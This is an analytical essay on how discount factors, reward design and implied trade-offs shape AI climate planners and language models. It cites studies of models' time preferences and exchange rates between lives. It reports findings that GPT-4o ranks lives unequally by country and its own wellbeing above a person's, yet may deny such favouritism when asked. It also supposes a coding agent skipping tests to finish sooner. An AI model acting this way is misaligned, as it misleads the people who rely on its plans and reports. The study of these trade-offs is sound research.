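The remaining use of γ is to express how much later outcomes matter, and it is not especially good for this. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that researchers adopted fixed discounting for practical reasons and that nobody had shown it to be a suitable model of human preferences in general. In one example, an agent walks forever along a high, middle or low path on a cliff, and can jump down but not climb back up. A person values the three walks at 50, 0 and 100, and also values several routes that include jumping down. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the best routes imply values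 of −30 for the high walk and −20 for the middle one, so the middle walk ranks above the high one even though the person prefers the high one. No other γ below 1 solves the problem.

Pitis also proves that, if preferences meet certain conditions of rationality, then for any γ below 1 there is some reward function under which the best plan scores highest. We therefore can't infer much from γ alone about a planner's concern for the future, since large later rewards can make up for heavy discounting. But the proof guarantees only that the best plan is ranked correctly. The reward function may rank the other plans wrongly, and a trained planner often ends up following one of them.

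Fedus and colleagues built a game-playing system that learned values for many discount factors at once and combined them into a hyperbolic pattern. They found that learning over several horizons often improved scores even when hyperbolic discounting was not the aim. Pitis later studied combining different discount factors. Climate planners, however, have mostly kept a single fixed γ, and the recent papers that report a value list it among the training details.

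### How the length of a step changes γ

Switching from yearly to monthly steps while keeping γ at 0.99 reversed the decision in the century-long case. The table shows results for other step lengths.

| Length of a step | Weight of a reward one year away at γ = 0.99 | γ that would discount by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 99.8% | 0.951 |
| One year | 99% | 0.990 |
| One month | 89% | 0.99917 |
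| One week | 59% | 0.99981 |
| One day | 2.6% | 0.99997 |

A planner with daily steps and γ = 0.99 gives a loss two years away less than a thousandth of the weight of a loss today. Copying this γ from a planner with yearly steps would therefore leave almost no weight on losses two or more years away.

Small changes also matter when γ is close to 1. Pitis points out that raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by more than 10%. Choosing γ for stable training therefore conflicts most with choosing it on ethical grounds when steps are short. A planner that acts monthly needs a γ of about 0.99992 to match Stern's pure time preference of 0.1% a year, and its estimates then depend on thousands of later steps. If training becomes unstable, a designer who returns γ to 0.99 as a routine fix also raises the yearly rate to nearly 13%.

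The yearly discount rate depends on what counts as a step, which isn't always obvious. Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, trained simulated countries to negotiate over emissions from 2016 to 2085 with γ = 0.999. Each year has three steps, in which countries propose agreements, accept or reject them, and then act. If the training program applies γ at every step, the discount rate is about 0.3% a year, and the final year has 81% of the weight of the first. If it applies γ once a year, the rate is 0.1% and the final year has 93%. Adding a round of talks to each year could therefore make the countries discount the future more heavily.

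### Where an undiscounted planner stops counting

A designer can avoid discounting by setting γ to 1 and giving the planner a last step. The designer's choice about time is then how long to make the episode, or complete run. The undiscounted GCAM-Gym score, for instance, stops in 2060. Carbon dioxide released just before then will cause damage for centuries, but the score includes almost none of that damage.

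In the century-long case, an undiscounted planner with a 70-year episode assigns zero value to preventing a loss of 20 units. Even a 7% discount rate leaves preventing that loss worth 0.02.

An episode's fixed end also changes what the planner does earlier in the episode. Suppose a measure costs 20 units and prevents 1 unit of damage in every later year for centuries. In an undiscounted episode of 35 years, the measure prevents 34 units if the planner takes it in year 1 but only 15 if it waits until year 20. The planner therefore stops taking such measures after year 15, although they would still do as much good.

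Designers can reduce this effect by adding a value for what happens after the episode ends. Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ended their episodes in 2050 and penalized each country at the last step for 15 further years of climate damage. They assumed that emissions would grow at the baseline rate from whatever level the countries had reached. In the example, this would keep the measure worthwhile until year 30. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues also added 15 years, so their countries take into account the years up to 2100. Lassen and colleagues call the penalty a pragmatic device and do not present it as a general solution. It counts damage in 2065 in full but ignores damage in 2066, which hardly anyone would defend as a view about later people.

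The value a planner assigns to the time after a run ends sometimes depends on how the program labels the ending. GCAM-Gym marks a run that reaches 2060 as "truncated" and one that fails as "terminated". Many learning algorithms add their own estimate of the rewards that would have followed a truncation, but count no rewards after a termination. A programmer who mixed up the two labels could therefore change how far ahead a system learns to plan without changing γ or the reward function.

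### Twelve regions planning to 2300

Biswas and colleagues built JUSTICE, which plans much further ahead than these systems. Its equations for the economy, climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions come from RICE50+, a 57-region descendant of DICE, and it adds a more realistic climate model called FAIR. To save computing time, Biswas and colleagues grouped the 57 regions into 12, each with its own learning agent. Every year from 2015 to 2300, each agent chooses how much to cut its region's emissions, in steps of ten percentage points.

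All twelve agents receive the same two rewards. One is world output after subtracting climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions. The other is 1 divided by the rise in global temperature since pre-industrial times. Because the training method can only use a single reward, Biswas and colleagues put the two on a similar scale and combined them using 100 pairs of weights. They trained the agents separately for each pair and repeated the process with ten random starting points. After they discarded every policy that another policy beat on both rewards, 22 policies remained.

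A planner that maximizes a weighted sum of rewards can miss reasonable compromises. If one policy scores 10 on the first reward and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both, no pair of weights makes the third policy best, though a government might well prefer it. Biswas and colleagues list the weighted sum among the simplifications their training method required.

They compared their 22 policies with the single policy that RICE50+ recommends. One of the 22, called the compromise policy, did slightly better on both total output and average temperature. It cut emissions sharply at the start. Early output was somewhat lower than under the RICE50+ policy, but later output was higher by hundreds of trillions of dollars. Under the RICE50+ policy, much of the effort to cut emissions came later and peaked only around 2150.

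The comparison does not show that learning agents plan better. RICE50+ maximises a welfare function of consumption per person, not the two rewards by which Biswas and colleagues judged it. If that function discounts the future, as such functions normally do, lower output in later centuries may be optimal under it. The climate models also differ. RICE50+ projects much lower long-run temperatures than the compromise policy, which reaches about 3.5°C by 2300, and Biswas and colleagues attribute the difference to the simpler climate model in RICE50+.

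### Value choices that remain in JUSTICE

Biswas and colleagues designed JUSTICE partly in response to complaints that models with a single objective recommend unfair policies. Having two objectives makes one trade-off visible, but the agents' rewards contain several other value choices that are the same in all 22 policies.

The output reward adds up dollars without equity weights, so a billion dollars lost in Africa counts the same as a billion lost in the United States, after adjusting for local prices.

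The reward also counts output rather than consumption, which matters if the agents decide how much to save. The main text lists the savings rate, from 0% to 100%, among each region's yearly decisions, but the appendix describes it as fixed from historical data. If the agents choose it, nothing in the reward discourages them from investing everything, and Arrow's worry about excessive saving would apply in an extreme form.

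The temperature reward, 1 divided by temperature, falls more and more slowly as the planet heats up, whereas most damage functions assume that each extra bit of warming does more harm than the last. The table shows how much an extra tenth of a degree counts at 3°C relative to 2°C.

| Penalty or reward | Used in | Extra 0.1°C at 3°C, relative to 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / temperature | JUSTICE | 0.45 |
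| Temperature squared | DICE | 1.5 |
| Square of warming above 1.5°C | GCAM-Gym | 2.8 |
| Temperature to the fourth power | Lassen and colleagues | 3.3 |

The JUSTICE temperature reward gives an even chance of 2°C or 4°C an average score of 0.375 and a certain 3°C a score of 0.333, so on this reward alone the agents should take the gamble. The other three formulas favour the certain 3°C. Without discounting, the JUSTICE reward also scores a century at 1°C followed by a century at 3°C higher than two centuries at 2°C. This may be one reason the agents cut emissions so early and then let temperatures climb, though the output reward also influences them.

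Harm also enters through the damage function. JUSTICE uses estimates by Kalkuhl and Wenz from more than 1,500 regions in 77 countries. In its equations, each year's warming permanently lowers the level of output but not its growth rate, so the agents learn in a world where staying hot without getting hotter causes no further loss. Neither reward counts deaths, except through any effect they have on output.

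The JUSTICE paper uses the symbol γ but does not give its value in the main text or the appendix. The years from 2100 onwards make up 70% of each run. They would have 67% of the total weight at γ = 0.999, 39% at 0.99 and only 1% at 0.95. Without the value of γ, readers cannot tell how much the 22 policies reflect concern for people in later centuries, even if they know the weights on the two rewards.

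The rewards do not include equity. Biswas and colleagues measured it afterwards by calculating a Gini coefficient for the emissions of the 12 regions. The compromise policy had the lowest average inequality, while under RICE50+ the coefficient rose to about 0.5 by 2100. But as the paper describes it, the index compares regions' total emissions rather than their emissions per person, so perfect equality would require India to emit no more than Japan. Like the equity penalty in GCAM-Gym, the index does not measure who bears the costs of the policy. Biswas and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that fair policies will need a separate equity reward based on regional damage and the cost of cutting emissions.

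### Taxes, negotiations and agreements

An earlier system, the AI Economist, had equality in its planner's objective from the start. In this system, which a team led by Stephan Zheng introduced in 2020, simulated workers earn money while a planner learns to set their taxes, and each side adapts to the other. In one version, the planner's score is productivity multiplied by an index of equality, so raising that index from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth a loss of up to 17% of productivity. That exchange rate follows from the designers' choice of formula and could not have been found by observing an economy. A different formula would have led to different taxes. Zhang and colleagues cite the AI Economist as related work in their GCAM-Gym paper, but their system has a single planner and no workers who respond to it.

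Zheng later helped to develop RICE-N, in which regions bargain with each other. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compared a world without negotiation to one where pairs of regions make deals and one where regions form a club with a carbon tariff at its border. Both forms of negotiation significantly reduced warming and spread the costs of cutting emissions more equitably, though production fell slightly. The distribution of these costs is a better measure of fairness than the emissions themselves.

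Each region in RICE-N maximises the utility of its own people's consumption, so no agent's objective covers the whole world. The weight poor regions get depends on their bargaining position. This helps predict what self-interested governments would do, but a designer who wants a recommendation still has to decide how to add up gains and losses across regions. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis*, similarly distinguish simulating how countries interact from planning a policy for one of them. They add that the modeller chooses the reward, and that this choice can be arbitrary.

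Moll-Elsborg and colleagues varied the amount of climate damage and the negotiation rules in a model with four identical countries. With no penalty for breaking agreements, raising the damage from low to high reduced peak warming from about 1.57°C to between 1.49°C and 1.53°C. With damage at the middle level, adding a small penalty reduced the peak from about 1.55°C to 1.48°C. In this model, what the countries valued therefore affected peak warming about as much as whether they had a reason to keep their agreements. A heavy penalty worked less well than a small one because countries avoided ambitious promises.

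The countries also shared the work very unevenly. Their costs and damage were identical, so an equal division would have given each of them 25% of the work. With low damage and no penalties, individual shares ranged from 1% to 59% across three training runs. Nobody chose this distribution, which arose from accidents of learning, but someone who saw only the final policy might easily mistake it for a judgement about who ought to do the work.

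### Missing experiments on γ and the welfare function

Climate economists learned how much δ and η matter by changing one setting and rerunning the model. No one seems to have run comparable experiments on reinforcement-learning planners. Biswas and colleagues varied the weights on output and temperature, and Moll-Elsborg and colleagues varied damage and penalties, but neither group reports a run where only γ changed. The GCAM-Gym experiments use the same reward weights throughout.

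The closest evidence comes from planners that do not learn by trial and error. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) describes one optimisation with the median δ and η from the survey by Drupp and colleagues and another with a higher discount rate, which generally led to weaker climate policy. Researchers also used a different search method to run the JUSTICE model with three welfare functions, and found that the best path for cutting emissions changed significantly.

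These results make it likely that γ has a large effect on learning planners too, but they cannot show how large. A learning planner could also respond differently because γ affects how well it learns. If a planner with γ = 0.99 does less about emissions than one with γ = 0.999, the reason may be that the first gives less weight to the future, or that the second learned badly.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by scoring every trained planner at every γ. The planner trained at γ = 0.999 ought to score best at that value. If the one trained at 0.99 beats it there, as the results of Amit and colleagues suggest could happen with limited data, then the difference between them is at least partly a failure of learning. Running the test on a model small enough to solve exactly would also help, because the researcher would then know the optimal policy at each γ.

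Computing time is no longer a strong reason to skip such tests. According to Lassen and colleagues, training can take ten million simulated steps, and their climate model takes almost half a second for each. That comes to more than seven weeks of computing. They trained a neural network to imitate the climate model, which cut the time for the climate calculations to about an hour and made each simulated step more than 100 times faster overall.

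### From simulators to deployed planners

All of these planners acted only in simulators. Their results can show which policies a given objective favors in a given model, and they can expose a badly designed reward before it does harm. But as Rudd-Jones and colleagues point out, a learned policy can be no more valid than the simulator behind it, and nobody can check a simulated century against the real one. They think it may be easier to identify policies that lead to disaster than to confirm that a policy is best. Biswas and colleagues warn that their policies may be unrealistic because the agents start cutting emissions in 2015. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept.

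*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that reinforcement-learning algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any sign of a problem, and that they are sensitive to their settings and starting points. Where economists can solve a model exactly, the exact method generally does as well or better. Outside simulators, the survey covers uses such as recommendations, pricing and stock control, where a company can often see within days or months whether a policy worked. The people who built a planner for the next century could not use such results to correct it during their careers.

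A mistake in how the objective measures harm can also go unnoticed in a simulator. In GCAM-Gym, the penalty for policy cost is based on revenue from the carbon price, divided by output. If a price were high enough to end emissions, it would raise no revenue, so the penalty would be zero however much people had spent on replacing fossil fuels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the figure does not measure lost consumption or welfare. In a benchmark, this would at worst produce a misleading ranking, but a government that used the same score to set a real carbon price could impose large costs that the score omits.

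Real planning has no final episode either. An operator might therefore let the planner look 35 years ahead and make a new plan every year, so that it never reaches the end. It would then have no reason to stop cutting emissions as a fixed date approached. But in the century-long case, the loss of 20 units would not come within its 35-year horizon until 65 years from now, and it can be prevented for 1 unit only today.

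## Measuring the trade-offs that language models make without being told

Anyone with access to a reinforcement-learning planner's settings can look up its discount factor. A language model that plans, like the one in the GCAM-Gym experiments, has no comparable setting for how much next year's money or a stranger's life counts, so researchers have to infer these trade-offs from its choices.

### Turning choices into rates

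The usual method is to offer a model a sum of money now or a larger sum later, and to vary the later sum until the choice changes. Suppose a model takes $100 now over $104 in a year, takes $106 in a year over $100 now, and splits evenly when the later sum is $105. The indifference point X after a wait of T years gives a yearly rate r through the formula

X = 100 · e^(rT)

Here T is 1 and X is 105, so r = ln 1.05, or about 4.9% a year. If X were still $105 but the wait were one month, r would be 12 × ln 1.05, or 59%. Small differences in X change r more when the wait is short. In a one-month question, changing X by ten cents changes the yearly rate by about 1.2 percentage points.

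*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an exchange rate as how much of one outcome an agent will give up for another. An agent that is indifferent between keeping two tokens and delivering one unit of environmental benefit has an exchange rate of two tokens per unit. Choices reveal only these ratios, because multiplying every weight in the agent's objective by the same positive number would leave its choices unchanged.

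### Implied interest rates

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, asked 16 models to choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half the runs, and then fitted a single yearly discount rate to each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 12 of the 16 fell between 4% and 8%. The table shows rates by length of wait for five of the models.

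| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% |

Mazeika and colleagues had earlier reported a different pattern. They had models choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months, and estimated the amount at which each model was indifferent for each delay. They then fitted an exponential curve, which has a constant yearly discount rate, and a hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o closely, while the exponential curve did not, and the hyperbolic fit improved with model size. They concluded that larger models place considerable weight on the distant future. That doesn't follow from the shape of the curve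 alone, since a hyperbolic curve can lose most of its height in the first year and then flatten out. The main analysis also excluded models without consistent curves, so the result doesn't cover them.

The later data fit a hyperbola poorly. Under hyperbolic discounting the implied rate keeps falling, but 12 of the 16 models had a higher rate at five years than at one year. GPT-4o's rate drops after the first month, but too fast for a simple hyperbola, which would fall only from 12.7% at one month to 12.0% at one year. The measured one-year rate was 5.7%.

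A fixed charge for any delay explains GPT-4o's answers better. If the model required a flat 64 cents for any delay plus 5.1% a year, its implied rate would be 12.7% at one month and 5.7% at one year, both matching the measured rates. The same charge and annual rate would give 6.3% at six months, close to the measured 6.4%, and 5.2% at five years, somewhat below the measured 6.0%. Fish and colleagues similarly suggest that the models may allow for the trouble of dealing with a later payment.

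The models' written reasons support this reading. In one run out of 20, Gemini 3 Pro Preview took $100 now over $105 in a month. Its explanation included the usefulness of cash in an emergency, the risk that the payer would default or the user would forget, and the mental load of waiting for an extra $5. These reasons may not be what produced the choice, but someone with a pure time preference of zero could give all of them. A perfectly patient person who can earn 5% at a bank should also take $100 now over $104 in a year. The implied rates are therefore closer to a market interest rate than to δ, and a designer who used them as δ would make the same mistake as one who used bond yields.

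### Deadlines and disorderly choices in smaller models

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard 27-question test of impatience. The test assumes that a sum due in D days has a present value of

sum / (1 + kD)

and estimates k, which is about 0.013 for people. The language models' values were 3 to 8 times lower. For people, $100 due in a year is worth about $17 now on this formula, and for the models it is worth between $39 and $63. The models were patient only by comparison, since even the 11.4% rate in the other study would make the same payment worth $89. Letting the models reason in writing first made one with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) more biased towards the present, and one with 8 billion more patient.

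The same researchers also tested whether models consider deadlines. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years, and stated when the money had to be available. With a deadline one to five years away, only the six-month option pays out in time. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, picked the ten-year option 47–53% of the time. Its answer depended mostly on the order of the options, and the size of the reward made almost no difference. Of the 30 models tested, only large commercial ones, including several Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4, chose coherently in 95–100% of cases. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

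A model that ignores the deadline has no meaningful discount rate for such a choice. Other tests of small models found similar inconsistencies. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered open models sums of up to $85 after waits of up to six months. A longer wait should require a larger premium, but for most of the models it did not, and for Qwen3-4B it required a smaller one. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, but switching its written reasoning on or off changed its implied discounting.

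*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tested 12 models on a list of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked where in the list they would first switch to the later payment. The models were then told to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini shifted strongly in the intended direction. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time, Llama 3.1 8B's answers were scattered, and GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to think of the future. The two responsive models also chose later payments when told to act as a finance minister and earlier ones when told to imagine a national disaster.

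The measure in this study is coarse because discount factors could range only from 0.62 to 0.95. If they apply to the four-week wait, even the most patient score would mean that money loses about half its value in a year. A model with a yearly rate of 4% and one with a rate of 40% would both get that score.

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Tak and colleagues tested open models, most of them small, while Fish and colleagues tested leading commercial ones and found that newer releases chose more consistently. On the index Fish and colleagues used, random choice scores 0.5 and perfect agreement with a single rate scores 1, and 15 of the 16 models scored at least 0.80. The form of the question probably matters too. GPT-4o scored 0.87 on this index when it could reason about one choice at a time, but its answers looked erratic when Mazyaki and colleagues asked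 it for only a single number.

Exact instructions seem to work better than general ones. When Fish and colleagues stated a yearly interest rate in the prompt, the 15 models they tested followed it in 94–100% of choices. The two studies tested mostly different models, so this is not a direct comparison. Still, a designer who cares about the discount rate has good reason to state a number instead of asking a model to think long-term.

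### Finding and steering the preference inside a model

A designer could also try to change the preference inside the model. To find which parts of Qwen3-4B determine such choices, Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded the model's internal signals while it processed one prompt and copied some of them into its processing of another. If the choice changes, the copied signals help to determine it. This method and three others identified layers 17 to 35, with an especially strong effect at one component of layer 24.

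This result gives only a rough location, because the region covers about half of the model. The region also isn't specific to time, since a simple classifier could read an unrelated quantity, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, from much of it with about 95% accuracy.

The researchers then added a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 77%. Subtracting the pattern made short-term answers more likely and shifted the model's free writing from long-range strategy to dealing with emergencies. A slightly larger change made the text worse.

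The effect was weaker at layer 26, where a classifier could best detect the preference. A developer therefore can't assume that the best layer for detecting a preference is also the best layer for changing it. Steering also might not fix the failure with deadlines. If only the six-month option can deliver in time, pushing the model towards the long term may make its choice worse. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the evidence for steering suggestive, and it comes from one small model.

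### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues applied forced choices to people as well as money. They asked models to choose between outcomes that involved different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a utility curve for each country:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

where N is the number of lives, and a and b are constants for that country. The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers at which two countries' curves reach the same height. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny that it favours any country.

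No rule that climate economists use would give this ranking. Valuing lives by income would put Americans above Pakistanis, and counting all lives equally would give a one-to-one rate. Mazeika and colleagues treat such results as a reason to change a model's utilities directly, and they retrained one model to match a simulated citizens' assembly.

A single exchange rate can mislead if the curves have different slopes. Suppose the slope a is 20% higher for American lives than for Japanese ones, and ten American lives equal one Japanese life. A thousand Japanese lives would then equal about 3,200 American ones, so the rate would fall from ten American lives per Japanese life to about three. A planner that used the ten-to-one rate in a decision about thousands of people would misrepresent the model's own choices.

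Fish and colleagues measured a different trade-off between people, in a simulated company with four workers of unequal productivity. In each of 30 periods, a model assigned tasks to the workers. It was told to maximise revenue and minimise pay differences, but not how to balance the two. Equal pay would cost the company about 30% of its revenue. On a scale from 0 for equality to 1 for revenue, 15 of the 16 models scored below 0.35, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69. A company that switched models could therefore change its pay policy without anyone deciding to.

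Averages can also hide large differences between runs. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 0.19, but each run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so the average alone would suggest fairly equal pay every time.

### Whether there is a stable value to measure

The main objection to all these figures is that a model's answers depend on the question's wording. If rewording the question changes the discount rate or exchange rate, the number may reflect the wording as much as the model.

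Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the same comparisons between outcomes to five models as bare questions and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates between them changed by a median factor of 2.47, far more than when the researchers only paraphrased the question. A change of that size could turn a rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life into four to one or 25 to one, and could reverse a rate of two to one.

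In a separate test, the models compared countries on qualities such as culture and beauty. All five favoured rich countries more when asked bare questions than they did on average across the five settings. Bare questions are therefore not a neutral starting point. Earlier studies mostly used them, so their results may come from one end of a model's range.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) found instability even without a change of task. It measured how models trade their own payoff against someone else's, and the results depended on whether a model chose for itself or predicted what others would choose. Reversing the order of the options made GPT-5.4-Nano less generous on average and GPT-5.4 more generous. Most of these studies average over both orders, which removes the bias from the estimate but not from a deployed system, which gets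 its options in only one order.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether six models value flights, apartments and hotels consistently when asked in two ways, once for the dollar value of each option and once for the price difference that would make two options equally attractive. A model that values one flight at $300 and another at $250 should give a difference of $50. The two kinds of answer persistently disagreed across the six models, so no single set of dollar values could explain both.

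Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistent choices as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) instead finds that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might be switching between rankings. If so, collecting more answers would give a more precise average of different values, but the model might never act on that average.

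Other evidence suggests that these trade-offs are stable. When Fish and colleagues gave the user one of 36 names, the names explained only 0.3% of the variation in implied interest rates, while the choice of model explained 98%. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that reordering the cases or swapping the patients' positions could change which patient a model chose, but had no clear effect on how it ranked characteristics such as age and drinking. Mazeika and colleagues found that their fitted utilities remained similar across translations into seven languages.

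These results conflict less than they seem to, because a name barely changes what a question is about, whereas a news article and a Reddit post require different kinds of judgement. Newer models may be both more consistent within one setting and more responsive to a change of setting. In the country comparisons, Trhlik and colleagues found the most sensitivity in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the least in Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model they tested.

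The objection therefore seems right about the numbers but too strong about the general pattern. A rough ranking of outcomes may carry over from one setting to another, but a planner that has to decide how many lives justify a given cost needs the exchange rate itself. A developer should measure that rate with the wording, role and task that the planner will have. Tests could also compare a model's general principles with its choices in reworded cases, as *Alignment Revisited* (2025) does for moral, risk and fairness preferences. Unstable trade-offs can still do harm, because a deployed planner has to make some trade-off and an accidental feature of the prompt may determine which one.

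### Whether the rankings guide behaviour

Even a stable ranking might have no effect outside the test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and replicated the earlier finding that models choose coherently. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94% of the others. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won.

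If a model's rankings motivated it, it should write better when promised an outcome it ranked highly. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work written for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The tasks left room for better work, since responses written after an explicit appeal to try hard won 77% of comparisons. Models also wrote worse when success would bring a plainly harmful outcome than when no outcome was promised.

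This is good evidence against treating the rankings as goals that a model works towards whenever it can. It is weaker evidence about planning, because a planner chooses between outcomes, and the rankings come from such choices. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted a model's donation advice and some of its refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the largest models, when asked open questions such as which painting to save from a fire, named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. A language model could therefore favour some people in the plans it recommends without working any harder to help them.

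### From dollars and months to generations

The behavioural tests of discounting used only money rewards and waits of up to ten years, so extending the results to a century requires a guess about the shape of the discount curve. GPT-5's rate of 4.9% leaves 95% of a sum's value after one year and 0.7% after a hundred. A model with k = 0.0016 on the 27-question test keeps 63% after one year and 1.7% after a hundred, so it discounts far more than GPT-5 over a year but less over a century. In the century-long case, preventing the loss of 20 units is worth 0.15 units at GPT-5's rate and 0.34 at the other model's, so neither model would spend the 1 unit needed to prevent it.

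A person who takes $100 now over $104 next year may still think that a death in 2126 is as bad as one today, so these models' choices about money don't show that they count people in the next century for almost nothing. To measure a model's δ, researchers would have to ask it about the same harm to equally well-off people at different dates, and state that the harm is equally certain in each case. They would also have to repeat the question in the settings where the model will work.

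Long tasks raise a further problem because an agent can make trade-offs over time without explicitly choosing between two dates. For example, a coding agent that skips a test to finish sooner accepts a greater risk of later failure. Rios-Sialer and colleagues list such agent settings as future work. A model's answers to questions about $100 might predict how often it takes that kind of shortcut, but these experiments did not test this.

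## Ways of exposing and contesting the choices in an AI objective

Tests on a finished language model can reveal some of its trade-offs, but only after training has produced them. The people a long-horizon planner will affect also need ways to find its value choices before it acts, and to object to them. Developers and researchers have proposed several methods, though few have been seriously tried.

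### A range of policies instead of one optimum

A planner that maximises a single score produces a single plan. Biswas and colleagues designed theirs to give policymakers a choice, and 22 policies remained after training. Because the planner reports output and temperature separately, it does not rank a policy with more output against one with less warming. The people reading the results must decide how much output it is worth giving up to avoid a tenth of a degree of warming. The experiment tested whether learning agents could produce such a set of policies, but not whether ministers could agree on one of them.

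The Pareto set of policies reveals a value choice only if the planner treats that choice as a separate objective. Suppose policy A gives a world output of 100 and warming of 2°C, while policy B gives 99 and 2.1°C but spares the poorest regions most of the damage. A is better on both listed objectives, so the planner discards B before anyone sees it.

Adding a third objective for poor regions would keep B in the running, but the method becomes less useful as objectives are added because it rules out fewer policies. If 100 policies have independent random scores, about 5 remain on average with two objectives, 14 with three and 44 with five. Somebody then has to choose among the remaining policies, and can easily bring back the hidden weights.

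### Reward Reports

Another approach is to make designers explain their objective in writing. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) argues that designers now have more ways of adjusting a reward function than anyone properly understands. It proposes a document that describes what a system optimises, to accompany the existing documents that describe training data and finished models.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a six-part form for documenting these choices. Designers state the planning horizon, list the measures in the reward and explain where those measures came from. If the reward combines several terms, they explain how they scaled each one. They also name measures that they monitor but left out of the reward, and groups whose interests they did not intend to consider. The rest of the form covers how people can contest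 a decision, what would trigger a review, and what has changed since the last version. One suggested trigger is a demand from a group of affected people who have the power to require an audit.

Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, to complete one of these reports. They wrote others for systems that play games, recommend content and control traffic. The examples show that the form can be filled in for very different systems, but not whether readers spot bad objectives or get them changed.

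The form would have been useful for GCAM-Gym because its designers would have had to explain why warming has a weight of 0.40 and inequality 0.15, and when their measure of policy cost is valid. Explaining when the measure is valid might have drawn attention to the carbon price so high that it raises no revenue and therefore appears to cost nothing.

A choice about time could still go unreported, because the questions cover the planning horizon but include no separate item for the discount factor, γ. A designer could truthfully report yearly steps to 2300 without mentioning a γ of 0.99, which leaves the last year with 6% of the weight of the first. The form should require either γ and the length of a step, or the yearly discount rate.

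### Published rules for model behaviour

Language models have no reward formula to copy into such a form, but some AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by source, putting its own fixed rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Models may pursue only goals that follow from these instructions. They must not set out to benefit humanity on their own initiative, but may consider that aim when interpreting a rule. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this is mostly direct alignment, with prohibitions to protect other people.

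OpenAI defends the arrangement in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It argues that if it trained models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. It also argues that even a very clever model could not work out the right balance by itself, because "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". That is a good reason to write value choices down, but a rule that leaves them to users helps only if users know there is a choice.

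Suppose a city official asks a model for a century-long flood plan and does not mention discounting. Under the Spec, the model should agree with the official on acceptable side effects and how to handle trade-offs, and ask about unclear preferences when practical. OpenAI's example record of such an agreement has fields for permitted tools, a time limit, a maximum cost and free text. A discount rate would have to go in the free text, and a model would put it there only if it identified the rate as a value choice. Otherwise the model might fall back on another rule and assume that users want roughly what an average reasonable person wants. For a flood plan, that could mean discounting future flood damage at a rate that reflects an average person's impatience.

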